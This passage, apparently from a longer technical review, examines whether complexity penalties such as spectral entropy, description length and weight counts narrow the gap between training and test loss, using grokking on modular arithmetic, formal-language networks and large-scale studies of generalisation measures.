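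| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 5 points |

Both networks make exactly the same mistakes, but the less confident one has less than half the test loss and about a quarter of the gap between training and test loss, because its loss on each wrong answer is 2.3 nats instead of 9.2. Scaling down the final layer's weights is enough to turn the more confident network into the less confident one, with almost no change in the number of bits needed to describe it.

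The penalty can also change which inputs the network classifies correctly, because it alters the gradients throughout training. Pereyra and colleagues reported an MNIST error of 1.17% with the penalty, which was 0.21 points below what Alemi and colleagues measured for the same design without it. But in Alemi and colleagues' runs, the confidence penalty reduced the error by only 0.02 points, or two test images. They attributed the difference to slightly different training settings, which suggests that the benefit on MNIST depends heavily on tuning.

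## Penalising spectral entropy on modular arithmetic

On image datasets, most penalties change test accuracy by only a few points, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of tuning. The gap between training and test performance is far wider on some small arithmetic tasks, and it closes within a single training run. A network can fit all its training examples in a few hundred steps, stay close to chance on new ones for thousands more, and then suddenly get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking.

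The typical task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible additions. The network trains on a fraction of them and is tested on the rest. Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 7 comes after 6.

The long delay is useful for studying complexity because the network, the data and the training method stay the same while the gap closes, so researchers can compare complexity at both ends of one run. Training loss is near zero for most of the delay, so test loss is almost the entire gap. The memorising solution and the general one should also differ greatly in description length. Storing the answers to 20% of the additions as an arbitrary table takes about 17,400 bits (2,554 answers at 6.82 bits each), while the rule fits on one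 line of code. If shorter descriptions go with narrower gaps anywhere, they should here. The task therefore favours a complexity penalty, since real images or text may have no comparably short rule.

### Spectral entropy and effective rank

DeMoss and colleagues penalised the number of directions that each weight matrix uses. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. If most of them are close to zero, most directions in the input barely affect the output, and far fewer numbers can describe the matrix.

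Spectral entropy measures how evenly the stretching is spread. It scales the singular values $\sigma_i$ to sum to one and applies the usual entropy formula to the resulting shares:

$$\bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H_{\text{svd}} = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i.$$

The effective rank is $e^{H_{\text{svd}}}$. Four equal singular values give an entropy of 1.39 and an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and an effective rank of about 1.18, although the matrix still has rank 4.

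Scaling a matrix scales all its singular values by the same factor and leaves their shares of the total unchanged, so a network cannot lower the spectral entropy penalty just by shrinking a matrix. Shrinking a matrix does lower an L2 penalty, because the sum of the matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values.

| Singular values | L2 penalty | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
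| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 1 |

L2 favours the first matrix and treats the other two as equal. Spectral entropy favours the third and treats the first two as equal.

Spectral entropy is not itself a description length because it ignores precision. A matrix with an effective rank of 1 can still hold a lot of information in the later digits of its weights. DeMoss and colleagues therefore combined the penalty with weight decay and added random noise to the weights, which limits their precision, as in Hinton and van Camp's method. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for subtraction and division. The spectral penalty had a coefficient of 0.1.

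### Measuring complexity by compression

To find out whether complexity had fallen, DeMoss and colleagues needed a measure of it. They first tried compressing the weights with bzip2, a standard file-compression program. The file size hardly changed during training, because most of it came from random digits in the weights. They then removed as much of this noise as they could before compressing:

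1. In each matrix, they keep the largest singular values until their shares add up to a threshold $\tau$, and drop the rest. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 weights, but with only 10 singular values left, about 6,400 numbers describe it.
2. They round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$.
3. If the loss has changed by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they compress the result with bzip2 and record the file size.
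4. They search over $\tau$ and $\Delta$ for the smallest file.

This made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than plain compression did. The main results use a tolerance of 1, which is loose because guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.7 nats, but the same pattern appeared at other tolerances.

The choice of compressor matters more. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the fall in complexity was no longer visible for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. The full method also suits the new penalty especially well, because its first step saves the most space on matrices of low effective rank, which the penalty produces.

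### Weight decay was enough to close the gap

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on four operations modulo 113, with six random starts for each. The models for addition and multiplication had one layer and were trained on 20% of the 12,769 equations. Those for subtraction and division had two layers and were trained on 30%.

The regularised networks' complexity rose while they memorised the training equations and fell as they generalised. Unregularised networks also memorised the equations, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. This is the clearest association between complexity and the gap between training and test loss in the experiments so far, and it fits the idea that a network generalises when it replaces a long table of answers with a short rule.

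It is much weaker evidence for the spectral penalty, because weight decay alone also produced generalisation on all four tasks.

| Training | Generalised | Final complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | No | High |
| Weight decay | Yes | Lower |
| Weight decay, noise and spectral penalty | Yes | Lowest |

DeMoss and colleagues always combined the spectral penalty with noise and weight decay, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would close the gap by itself. They also did not test noise and weight decay without the penalty. The full combination produced the least complex networks, with the lowest effective rank and the highest compressibility. It could not have reduced the final gap much further, since weight decay had already closed it. The combination might still have helped networks generalise sooner or from fewer examples, but DeMoss and colleagues claim neither.

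The code-length bound does not explain the result either. With 2,554 training equations, the bound can rule out an error rate of 100% only if the network fits into about 7,400 bits. For the one-layer network, which has over 200,000 weights, that is about 0.03 bits per weight. The penalised networks had the best bounds, but every bound was vacuous, even for networks that answered the test questions almost perfectly.

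Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, had earlier found a similar fall in complexity with a measure that does not involve compressing weights. They estimated how many separate linear functions a network uses. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and checked whether the output also moved in a straight line. If it did, the network was applying the same linear function to both inputs. They put the results for all pairs in a matrix and calculated the entropy of its scaled eigenvalues in bits. Two to the power of this entropy estimates the number of linear functions, much as effective rank estimates the number of directions.

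Liu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with weight decay on three tasks, including addition modulo 31. The count fell between memorisation and generalisation and had a nearly linear relation to test loss, while the L2 norm's relation was more complicated.

On one task, a digit-by-digit comparison of two five-digit binary numbers, the count rose again from 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, then fell a second time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was moving between two correct solutions, one that handles three cases per digit and one that handles four. If so, complexity can change by a third while the gap between training and test loss stays closed.

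### Much of the simplification can come later

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that much of a network's simplification can happen after the gap closes, too late to have helped close it. The study tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. In fully connected networks, this rank was three to five times higher when the network generalised than at the end of training, and it took at least 10,000 steps after generalisation to settle. In one setting, it fell from about 48 to about 12.

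The delay depended on the design of the network. A transformer without layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each layer's activations, had completed 87% of the fall in rank by the time it generalised. Adding layer normalisation and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. The fully connected networks were in between, at 66%.

In the transformer with layer normalisation, three quarters of the fall in effective rank came after generalisation, so that part cannot have caused it. The remaining quarter could still have been what mattered, and other measures of complexity may fall earlier. But a low effective rank at the end of training is poor evidence that a falling rank closed the gap. Truong also disputes a finding by Yunis and colleagues that networks reach low-rank solutions at the moment they generalise.

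### Keeping entropy high delays generalisation

A correlation between complexity and the gap cannot show which drives the other. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to settle this by manipulating the entropy. They measured it in the network's last internal representation instead of its weights. They computed the covariance matrix of the representation's 128 numbers over 512 inputs, then divided the entropy of its eigenvalues by the maximum possible value, $\ln 128$. A value of 1 means the representation varies equally in all directions, and 0 means it varies in only one.

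With ordinary training on addition modulo 97, one-layer transformers fitted their training data in about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to generalise. By then, their spectral entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to 0.61, equivalent to a drop from 44 effective dimensions to 19. The entropy's distance from this final value explained about half of the variation in how much longer a network needed to generalise, compared with 7% for the norm of the weights.

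Truong and colleagues blended each representation with 10% of another example's during training to stop the entropy from falling. In other runs, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the same course as in ordinary training.

| Training | Networks that generalised | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Blending | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Blending, norms matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

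Blending the representations delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when the norms were matched. A change in the norm therefore does not explain the delay. This is the most direct evidence here that a fall in entropy helps to close the gap. But blending also changes the task, because the final layer has to give the right answer from a representation that contains part of a different example, and this could slow learning regardless of the entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out side effects on the gradients or the optimiser. Rescaling the weights may also have had side effects, since it lengthened the delay.

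It is also unclear whether entropy has to fall below any particular value. Truong and colleagues report that it dropped below a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in every ordinary run. But that threshold is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Because entropy was still falling steadily, runs with values above 0.609 must have generalised before reaching the threshold. Truong and colleagues also write that blending kept entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten blended networks eventually generalised. If this is literally true, the fall speeds up generalisation but is not necessary for it.

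In another experiment from the same paper, low entropy was not enough for a network to generalise. A fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41 fitted its training data, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the transformers' threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its representation had become simple, but the main directions were almost unrelated to the periodic patterns that solve modular addition. A penalty on this entropy would have been small for this network, even though the gap between its training and test accuracy was almost as wide as possible.

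Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture, citing earlier work in which fully connected networks never generalised on modular arithmetic. Architecture can't be the general explanation, because Liu and colleagues had already trained fully connected networks that generalised on this task. But the counterexample is still valid, whatever caused the failure.

These results need independent replication. They come from a team of four led from a small company in Hanoi, and the paper contains some errors. It gives the correlation between weight norm and entropy as −0.248, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. It also reports identical results for multiplication and subtraction, with an average of 21,560 steps to generalise and a threshold of 0.589.

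### Generalising without a complexity penalty

The networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained without regularisation never generalised, which suggests that something has to push a network towards simplicity. But Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that such failures happen because rounding errors stop the training.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its output scores, which changes none of its answers. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the correct answer's score exceeds all the others by more than about 16, the computer calculates a loss of exactly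 zero, and the gradient for the correct answer disappears. If this happens for enough examples, the network stops learning before it has generalised.

Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing $e^x$ in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly, $x+1$ for positive scores and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on 40% of the additions modulo 113, without weight decay. Test accuracy stayed at chance with the standard softmax, but the networks generalised with the replacement, even though the norm of their weights increased substantially. Closing the gap on this task therefore doesn't require a norm penalty or any other complexity penalty.

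Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimiser to remove the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. With this change, networks generalised without the long delay, and a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. The delay also depended on the input format. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together.

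This gives a second explanation for why weight decay worked in the experiments by DeMoss and colleagues. It may have kept the output scores small enough for training to continue, and the fall in complexity may have followed from learning the rule. Prieto and colleagues argue that limiting the scores is the main role of weight decay in grokking. Their evidence does not fully settle the matter, because they used larger training sets and measured the norm of the weights but not their description length. Their networks may well have become simpler in bits as they generalised. But the experiments do show that a network can generalise without a penalty.

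### Test accuracy can collapse again

The gap can reopen after it has closed. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A small amount of weight decay largely prevented the collapse, so a norm penalty can help keep the gap closed even on a task where the network can close it without one.

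Absolute weight entropy also fell sharply during the collapse. Other researchers had proposed such a fall as a sign of generalisation, but here the gap widened. However, absolute weight entropy is a poor measure of complexity in bits. Its formula is $-\sum |w|\log|w|$, and the weights $w$ do not sum to one, so it is not the entropy of a distribution and depends heavily on their scale. After the collapse, the first layer contained a weight of about −14.8, which alone lowers the sum by 40.

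Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, saw a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Their figures show test accuracy falling from 97% to 68% on average, although they describe it as collapsing to chance, which would be below 1%. The change in the embedding fits the link between simplicity and a narrow gap better than the MNIST result does. Networks usually solve this task with a few periodic patterns. The same six frequencies accounted for 28% of the embedding's variation before the network generalised, 89% when it generalised well, and 12% after test accuracy fell.

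## Penalising exact description length on formal languages

Most of the penalties so far use an estimate of the number of bits in a network or an upper limit on it. A network with a few dozen connections is small enough to write out in full in a fixed code, so the penalty can use the exact number of bits. Researchers in Tel Aviv and Paris have done this for formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The language $a^nb^n$, for example, contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's.

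A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Because $n$ is random, even a perfect predictor has some loss. If each a has a 70% chance of being followed by another a, the minimum is 2.94 bits per string on average. Researchers can calculate this minimum here, but they rarely know it for images or text.

### Writing a network out in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks with any number of units and any pattern of connections. Some connections are recurrent, which means they carry a unit's value over from the previous step and give the network a memory. The code for a network contains the number of units, then each unit's bias, outgoing connections and activation function. A linear function takes 0 bits, a sigmoid 4 and a step function 8.

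The code represents every weight as a fraction. The code for a whole number is a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The code for a weight consists of a sign bit and the codes for its numerator and denominator.

| Weight | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 |
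| 0.1001 | 1,001/10,000 | 51 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 |

A norm penalty would rank 0.02234 as the simplest of these weights and 127 as by far the most complex. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives the extreme example of a network that stores all of *War and Peace* in the digits of one small weight.

The objective is the number of bits for the network plus the number for the training strings. Gradient descent cannot minimise it. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 barely changes the network's output but raises the cost of the weight from 13 bits to 51, and a network cannot add a fraction of a unit. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead:

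1. Create a large population of random networks.
2. Pick two and compare their total description lengths.
3. Copy the better one with a random change, such as a new connection, a different numerator or one unit fewer.
4. Replace the worse one with this altered copy.
5. Repeat for 25,000 generations and keep the best network.

### Searching from random networks

The table shows test loss in bits per symbol after training on 500 strings, or on 400 pairs of numbers for binary addition. Dyck-1 is the language of correctly matched brackets. The last column is for the best of 84 standard recurrent networks, which differed in design, size and norm penalty.

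| Task | Best possible | Description-length penalty | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.510 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.554 |
| $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.636 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.930 |
| Binary addition | 0 | 0 | 0.721 |

Except on Dyck-1, the test examples are longer or larger than any in training, so the test measures extrapolation as well as the gap in the strict sense. The penalised networks are also small enough to check by hand. The one for $a^nb^n$ has a single unit that counts up for each a and down for each b. Lan and colleagues proved that its probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every $n$, which a finite test set could not show.

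This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the standard networks had fixed designs and learned by gradient descent. The method also needed enough data. With only 100 training strings, its loss on Dyck-1 was 1.107, worse than the best standard network's 0.945.

The search failed on Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket and requires the network to remember the order in which they opened. A hand-built network that does this had a total description length of 147,804 bits, while the best one the search found had 148,497. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search did not find it.

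### Ranking a correct network against a trained one

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares two small LSTMs of the same design to separate the effect of the objective from that of the search. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network in which gates control what the memory keeps. One network's weights were set by hand so that it handles $a^nb^n$ for every $n$. The other network was the best of 3,360 training runs. It was trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and first failed at $n=73$.

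The two networks had the same training loss to three digits, so the penalty determined which one scored better. The table gives the lowest penalised loss near each network, with a penalty weight of 0.1 for the norms.

| Penalty | Near the correct network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The correct network needs weights of 127 and 254 to hold its gates fully open or shut. These weights take few bits to write down, but norm penalties on them are large.

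The 2024 paper also reports that the correct network is a local minimum under the description-length objective but not under the norm penalties. This is weaker evidence, because the test moved all the weights in random directions, which turns almost every short fraction into a long one. A wrong network with short fractions would therefore look like a minimum too.

### Six languages, starting from a correct network

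In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) put a correct network into the genetic algorithm's starting population and checked whether the search kept it when the objective used a description-length penalty, L1, L2 or no penalty. In the runs without a penalty, they capped the description length at about three times that of the correct network.

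Besides $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and the two bracket languages, the experiments used nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each training set had 500 strings. The test sets contained every string up to a length limit, weighted by its true probability, so the test loss approximates the loss on fresh strings from the same source.

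Each cell below gives the final network's description length in bits, then the percentage by which its test loss differs from the best possible.

| Language | Correct network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 | 139; +0.1 | 460; +0.2 | 600; +11.4 | 430; +13.0 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 | 241; 0.0 | 366; +0.1 | 602; +3.2 | 736; +0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113; +0.1 | 753; +7.5 | 1,140; +10.7 | 353; +15.1 |
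| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327; +2.0 | 1,629; +16.1 | 2,248; +21.3 | 1,757; +12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431; −0.4 | 1,268; +1.0 | 1,200; +1.4 | 3,004; +7.0 |
| Toy English | 870 | 414; +2.0 | 1,215; +12.6 | 1,330; +21.0 | 2,625; +39.4 |

The description-length penalty gave the shortest network and the test loss closest to the optimum on all six languages. It also kept the gap between training and test loss narrow, with training losses within 0.4% of the true rule's loss on the same strings. Every other network had a training loss 0.1% to 6.1% below the true rule's, which is possible only by fitting chance patterns in the sample. On Dyck-1, for example, the L2 network's loss was 4.2% below the optimum on training strings and 10.7% above it on test strings.

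Among the other networks, fewer bits did not reliably mean a lower test loss. On Dyck-1, the unpenalised network had less than a third as many bits as the L2 network but a higher test loss. Toy English is the only language on which all four networks rank in the same order by bits and by test loss. The unpenalised networks all ended near their cap, so their bit counts partly reflect the cap Abudy and colleagues chose.

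The size of these deviations also depends on an arbitrary constant. A network that gives zero probability to a symbol that does occur has an infinite loss, and this happened in 16 of the 18 runs without the description-length penalty. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with $10^{-10}$, which gives each such symbol a loss of about 33 bits. A smaller constant would have given these networks a higher loss. The penalised network for Toy English also gave zero probability to symbols that can occur, so it rules out some grammatical sentences.

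On Dyck-2, the objective gave a slightly wrong network a better score than the correct one. The final network was 252 bits shorter than the correct one and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings. With 20,000 strings, the number Lan and colleagues used for this language in 2021, the same difference per string would add up to about 350 bits, and the correct network would score better. Whether the objective selects the true rule therefore depends on the amount of data.

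### How far the design favours the penalty

Because the starting population included the correct network, this experiment tests which solutions an objective keeps, but not whether training can find them. For Dyck-1, the correct network came from an earlier search that used the description-length penalty. In the 2021 results, the search found the simplest rules from random networks but failed on Dyck-2.

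All six rules also take fewer than 1,000 bits in the chosen code. Such short rules favour the penalty, as they do in modular arithmetic. By the bound in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a learner that picks the shortest description fitting the data needs fewer examples when the true rule is shorter.

The test sets are less demanding than they may seem. The one for $a^nb^n$ extends a thousand lengths beyond the training strings, but strings with $n$ above 20 have a total probability of less than 0.1%, so they carry little weight. The bracket tests stop at ten symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. Each figure also comes from a single run.

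Another possible objection is that Abudy and colleagues do not report tuning the norm penalties. In the full results in Abudy's thesis, the L1 network for Dyck-1 had a larger norm than the correct network but a training loss 56 bits lower. At a penalty weight above about 3, the L1 objective would have ranked the correct network higher. A heavy enough penalty would also have reversed the ranking on Dyck-2. But on the other four languages, the networks trained with L1 and L2 had both a smaller norm and a lower training loss than the correct network, so no penalty weight could have made those objectives rank the correct network higher. Tuning might still have led to some other network with a lower test loss.

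### Fixing the architecture

Engineers usually apply norm penalties to a network whose units and connections are already fixed. Abudy and colleagues therefore repeated the search, changing only weights and biases and starting from a population of identical correct networks. The table shows the percentage by which test loss exceeds its best possible value.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
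|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| Toy English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

On the first three languages, most of the earlier gap to the optimum disappeared. The L2 network for Dyck-1, for example, went from 10.7% above the optimum to 1.2%. Much of the overfitting on these languages had therefore come from extra units and connections, which a norm penalty barely discourages if their weights are small. The larger networks for the other three languages had enough weights to overfit without adding units or connections, and for these languages the choice of penalty still made a large difference.

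### Gradient descent from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues had correct networks that used only smooth functions for three of the languages, and they also trained these networks by gradient descent. They could not include the description-length penalty, and they set the weight of each norm penalty to 1. The last four columns again show the percentage by which test loss exceeds the optimum.

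| Language | Bits at the start | Bits after training, no penalty | Start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 274 | 5,524 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 599 | 20,043 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 148 | 4,876 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

They conclude that standard objectives push networks away from perfect solutions. But training without a penalty did almost no harm, and the norm penalties did more. On Dyck-1, both norm penalties also raised the training loss by more than 1%, so part of the harm came from a worse fit to the data rather than from overfitting. The weights had barely moved by the end of training. Under L1, the sum of their absolute values for $a^nb^n$ fell only from 56.9 to 56.2, so the experiment shows which way the weights drift but not where they would end up.

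Without a penalty, the description of the $a^nb^n$ network became 20 times as long, while its test loss rose by about 0.1 per cent. Tiny adjustments to the weights had turned short fractions into long ones. An exact bit count in this code, like the file size of an ordinary network, therefore includes a lot of detail that has almost no effect on what the network does.

### A description-length objective for transformers

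The genetic search does not scale well. For networks with fewer than 30 units, it used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run. Abudy's thesis suggests smooth approximations to the penalty as one way forward.

Shaw and colleagues designed their version of the noisy-weight penalty for this purpose, and also to make the choice of code matter less. Kolmogorov complexity has a useful property here. Translating a program from one programming language to another adds at most the length of a translator, so the choice of language changes the shortest length by no more than a constant. Shaw and colleagues proved that a smooth penalty for transformers can have a similar guarantee:

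1. Most of the weights take fixed values that make the transformer an interpreter, able to run any program within its limits of time and memory.
2. The program sits in a list of trainable numbers placed in front of the input, with −1 or 1 for each bit.
3. These numbers share a coding distribution with two narrow peaks of equal probability, at −1 and 1. Fixing a number at one peak takes exactly one bit. A number that the program does not use can keep the whole coding distribution, which takes no bits.

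A program of $k$ bits therefore takes $k$ bits plus a constant to encode, however large the transformer is. So the objective's minimum is at most a constant above the length of the shortest total description that uses any program within those limits. If the prior over weights had the single broad peak that weight decay implies, each bit of the program would take more than one bit to encode.

The guarantee applies only to the minimum of the objective, and training from random weights ended far from that minimum on the odd-or-even task. The trained network took 2.8 million bits, whereas sending the labels of all 100,000 training strings without a network, and so learning nothing, would take only 100,000 bits.

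Changing the optimiser did not help. Shaw and colleagues had used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the network still took 2.4 million bits to describe, and encoding the labels took another 158,000 bits, more than guessing would need. The network's accuracy on longer strings was 49.6%.

The collapse of the coding distribution to a single peak may be part of the cause, since the proof relies on separate peaks to encode each bit of a program compactly. This collapse happened in a two-layer network that only had to copy four binary digits, so the difficulty is not limited to deep transformers.

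### Counting weights instead of bits

The penalty that Barth and von Petersenn put on the number of non-zero weights is cruder but easier to train. One of their methods replaces this count with the smooth function

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\beta|\theta_i|}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights and $\beta$ sets how sharply the function rises from zero. With $\beta = 10$, weights of 1 and 100 both add almost exactly 1, while a weight of 0.01 adds about 0.1. The penalty has a slope near zero that gradient descent can follow, and it does not push large weights to shrink. After training, Barth and von Petersenn set the smallest weights to exactly zero.

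With this method, they removed seven eighths of the weights of an ImageNet classifier and lowered its error by 1.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they kept only one weight in 82 and lowered the error by 0.9 points. In the teacher-student experiments, test loss was high for very small and very large models and lowest in between. The model with the lowest test loss was slightly larger than the one with the shortest total description, so minimising description length exactly would have made the model a little too simple.

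A modified L1 penalty did about as well on text. The method shrinks the weights until a stable set remains, then trains that set further without a penalty. It compressed 1.2 gigabytes of Wikipedia to 214 megabytes, including the model, compared with 239 megabytes for the smooth count. A norm penalty can therefore shorten descriptions effectively when it is used mainly to choose which weights to remove.

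Counting weights still misses much of what the exact code measures. Each weight counts the same however much information its digits hold, so 0.1 counts as much as 0.02234. Barth and von Petersenn add that the count ignores symmetries and repeated patterns among the weights, which a short program could exploit.

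## Does measured complexity follow the gap across many trained networks?

Most of the experiments so far added a penalty and looked at its effect on a few networks. Researchers can also leave the training objective alone, train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, and check whether the less complex ones have smaller gaps between training and test loss. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, prefer this approach because a penalty can fail even if it uses the right measure of complexity. The penalty may make the objective too hard to minimise, as it probably did for Shaw and colleagues' transformers. Or gradient descent may already favour the kind of simplicity that the penalty rewards, so that adding it changes little.

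### How a grid of settings can mislead

To score how well a measure follows the gap, Jiang and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A pair agrees if the network with the higher complexity also has the wider gap. A perfect measure scores 1, an unrelated one scores about 0, and one that ranks every pair backwards scores −1. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs agree.

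To get a wide range of gaps, researchers usually train a network for every combination of a few settings, such as depth and dropout. This grid can produce a correlation between measured complexity and the gap even if complexity has no effect on the gap. The numbers below are invented.

| Network | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no dropout | 100 | 10 |
| Shallow, dropout | 110 | 9 |
| Deep, no dropout | 60 | 7 |
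| Deep, dropout | 70 | 6 |

The more complex network has the wider gap in four of the six pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.33. Each of those four pairs compares a shallow network with a deep one. In the other two pairs, the networks have the same depth and the more complex one has the narrower gap. Depth affects both complexity and the gap, so the correlation is no reason to expect that lowering complexity at a fixed depth would narrow the gap.

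Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one setting, then average the results over the settings. In the example, $\tau$ is −1 for dropout and 1 for depth, so the average is 0. On their real networks, a measure that ranked networks by depth and otherwise at random would have an ordinary $\tau$ of 0.36 but an average of 0.11.

Differences in training loss can mislead in a similar way. If every network trains for the same number of steps, some fit their data more closely than others, and training loss alone predicts the gap well. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01.

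### Norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" tested over 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its main grid varied seven settings with three values each, giving 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. The gap here is between training and test error rates rather than losses.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
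|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound multiplies together each layer's largest singular value. The path norm squares every weight, multiplies the squares along each path from input to output, and adds the products. The last row, included for comparison, is the true gap with noise of two percentage points added.

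Of the measures in the table, the PAC-Bayes measure is the closest to a count of bits. Jiang and colleagues find the largest noise level $\sigma$ that they can apply to every weight while keeping the training error at 10% or less. If the prior and the trained distribution are both Gaussians with noise level $\sigma$, and the prior has mean zero, the KL divergence is the squared norm of the weights divided by $2\sigma^2$. The measure is therefore a rough description length for noisy weights. The sharpness measure uses the most damaging weight change of a given size instead of random noise.

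These results favour measures that account for precision over those based only on size. The plain norm barely predicted the gap, and the spectral-norm bound tended to be higher for networks with smaller gaps. Norms did particularly badly with dropout, because more dropout usually narrowed the gap but increased the norm of the weights. Even the PAC-Bayes measure scored −0.08 when only dropout varied.

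*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging. A measure that is right for nine changes of setting and wrong for the tenth has a good average but misleads anyone who relies on it for the tenth. The paper tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in only one setting (learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples). All the networks had zero training error, so the gap equalled the test error.

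Every measure had at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. For example, a PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight did well when depth increased from three to four, but failed completely from four to five. All the measures predicted the effect of width poorly, partly because that effect was so small. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 showed a difference in the gap that exceeded random variation.

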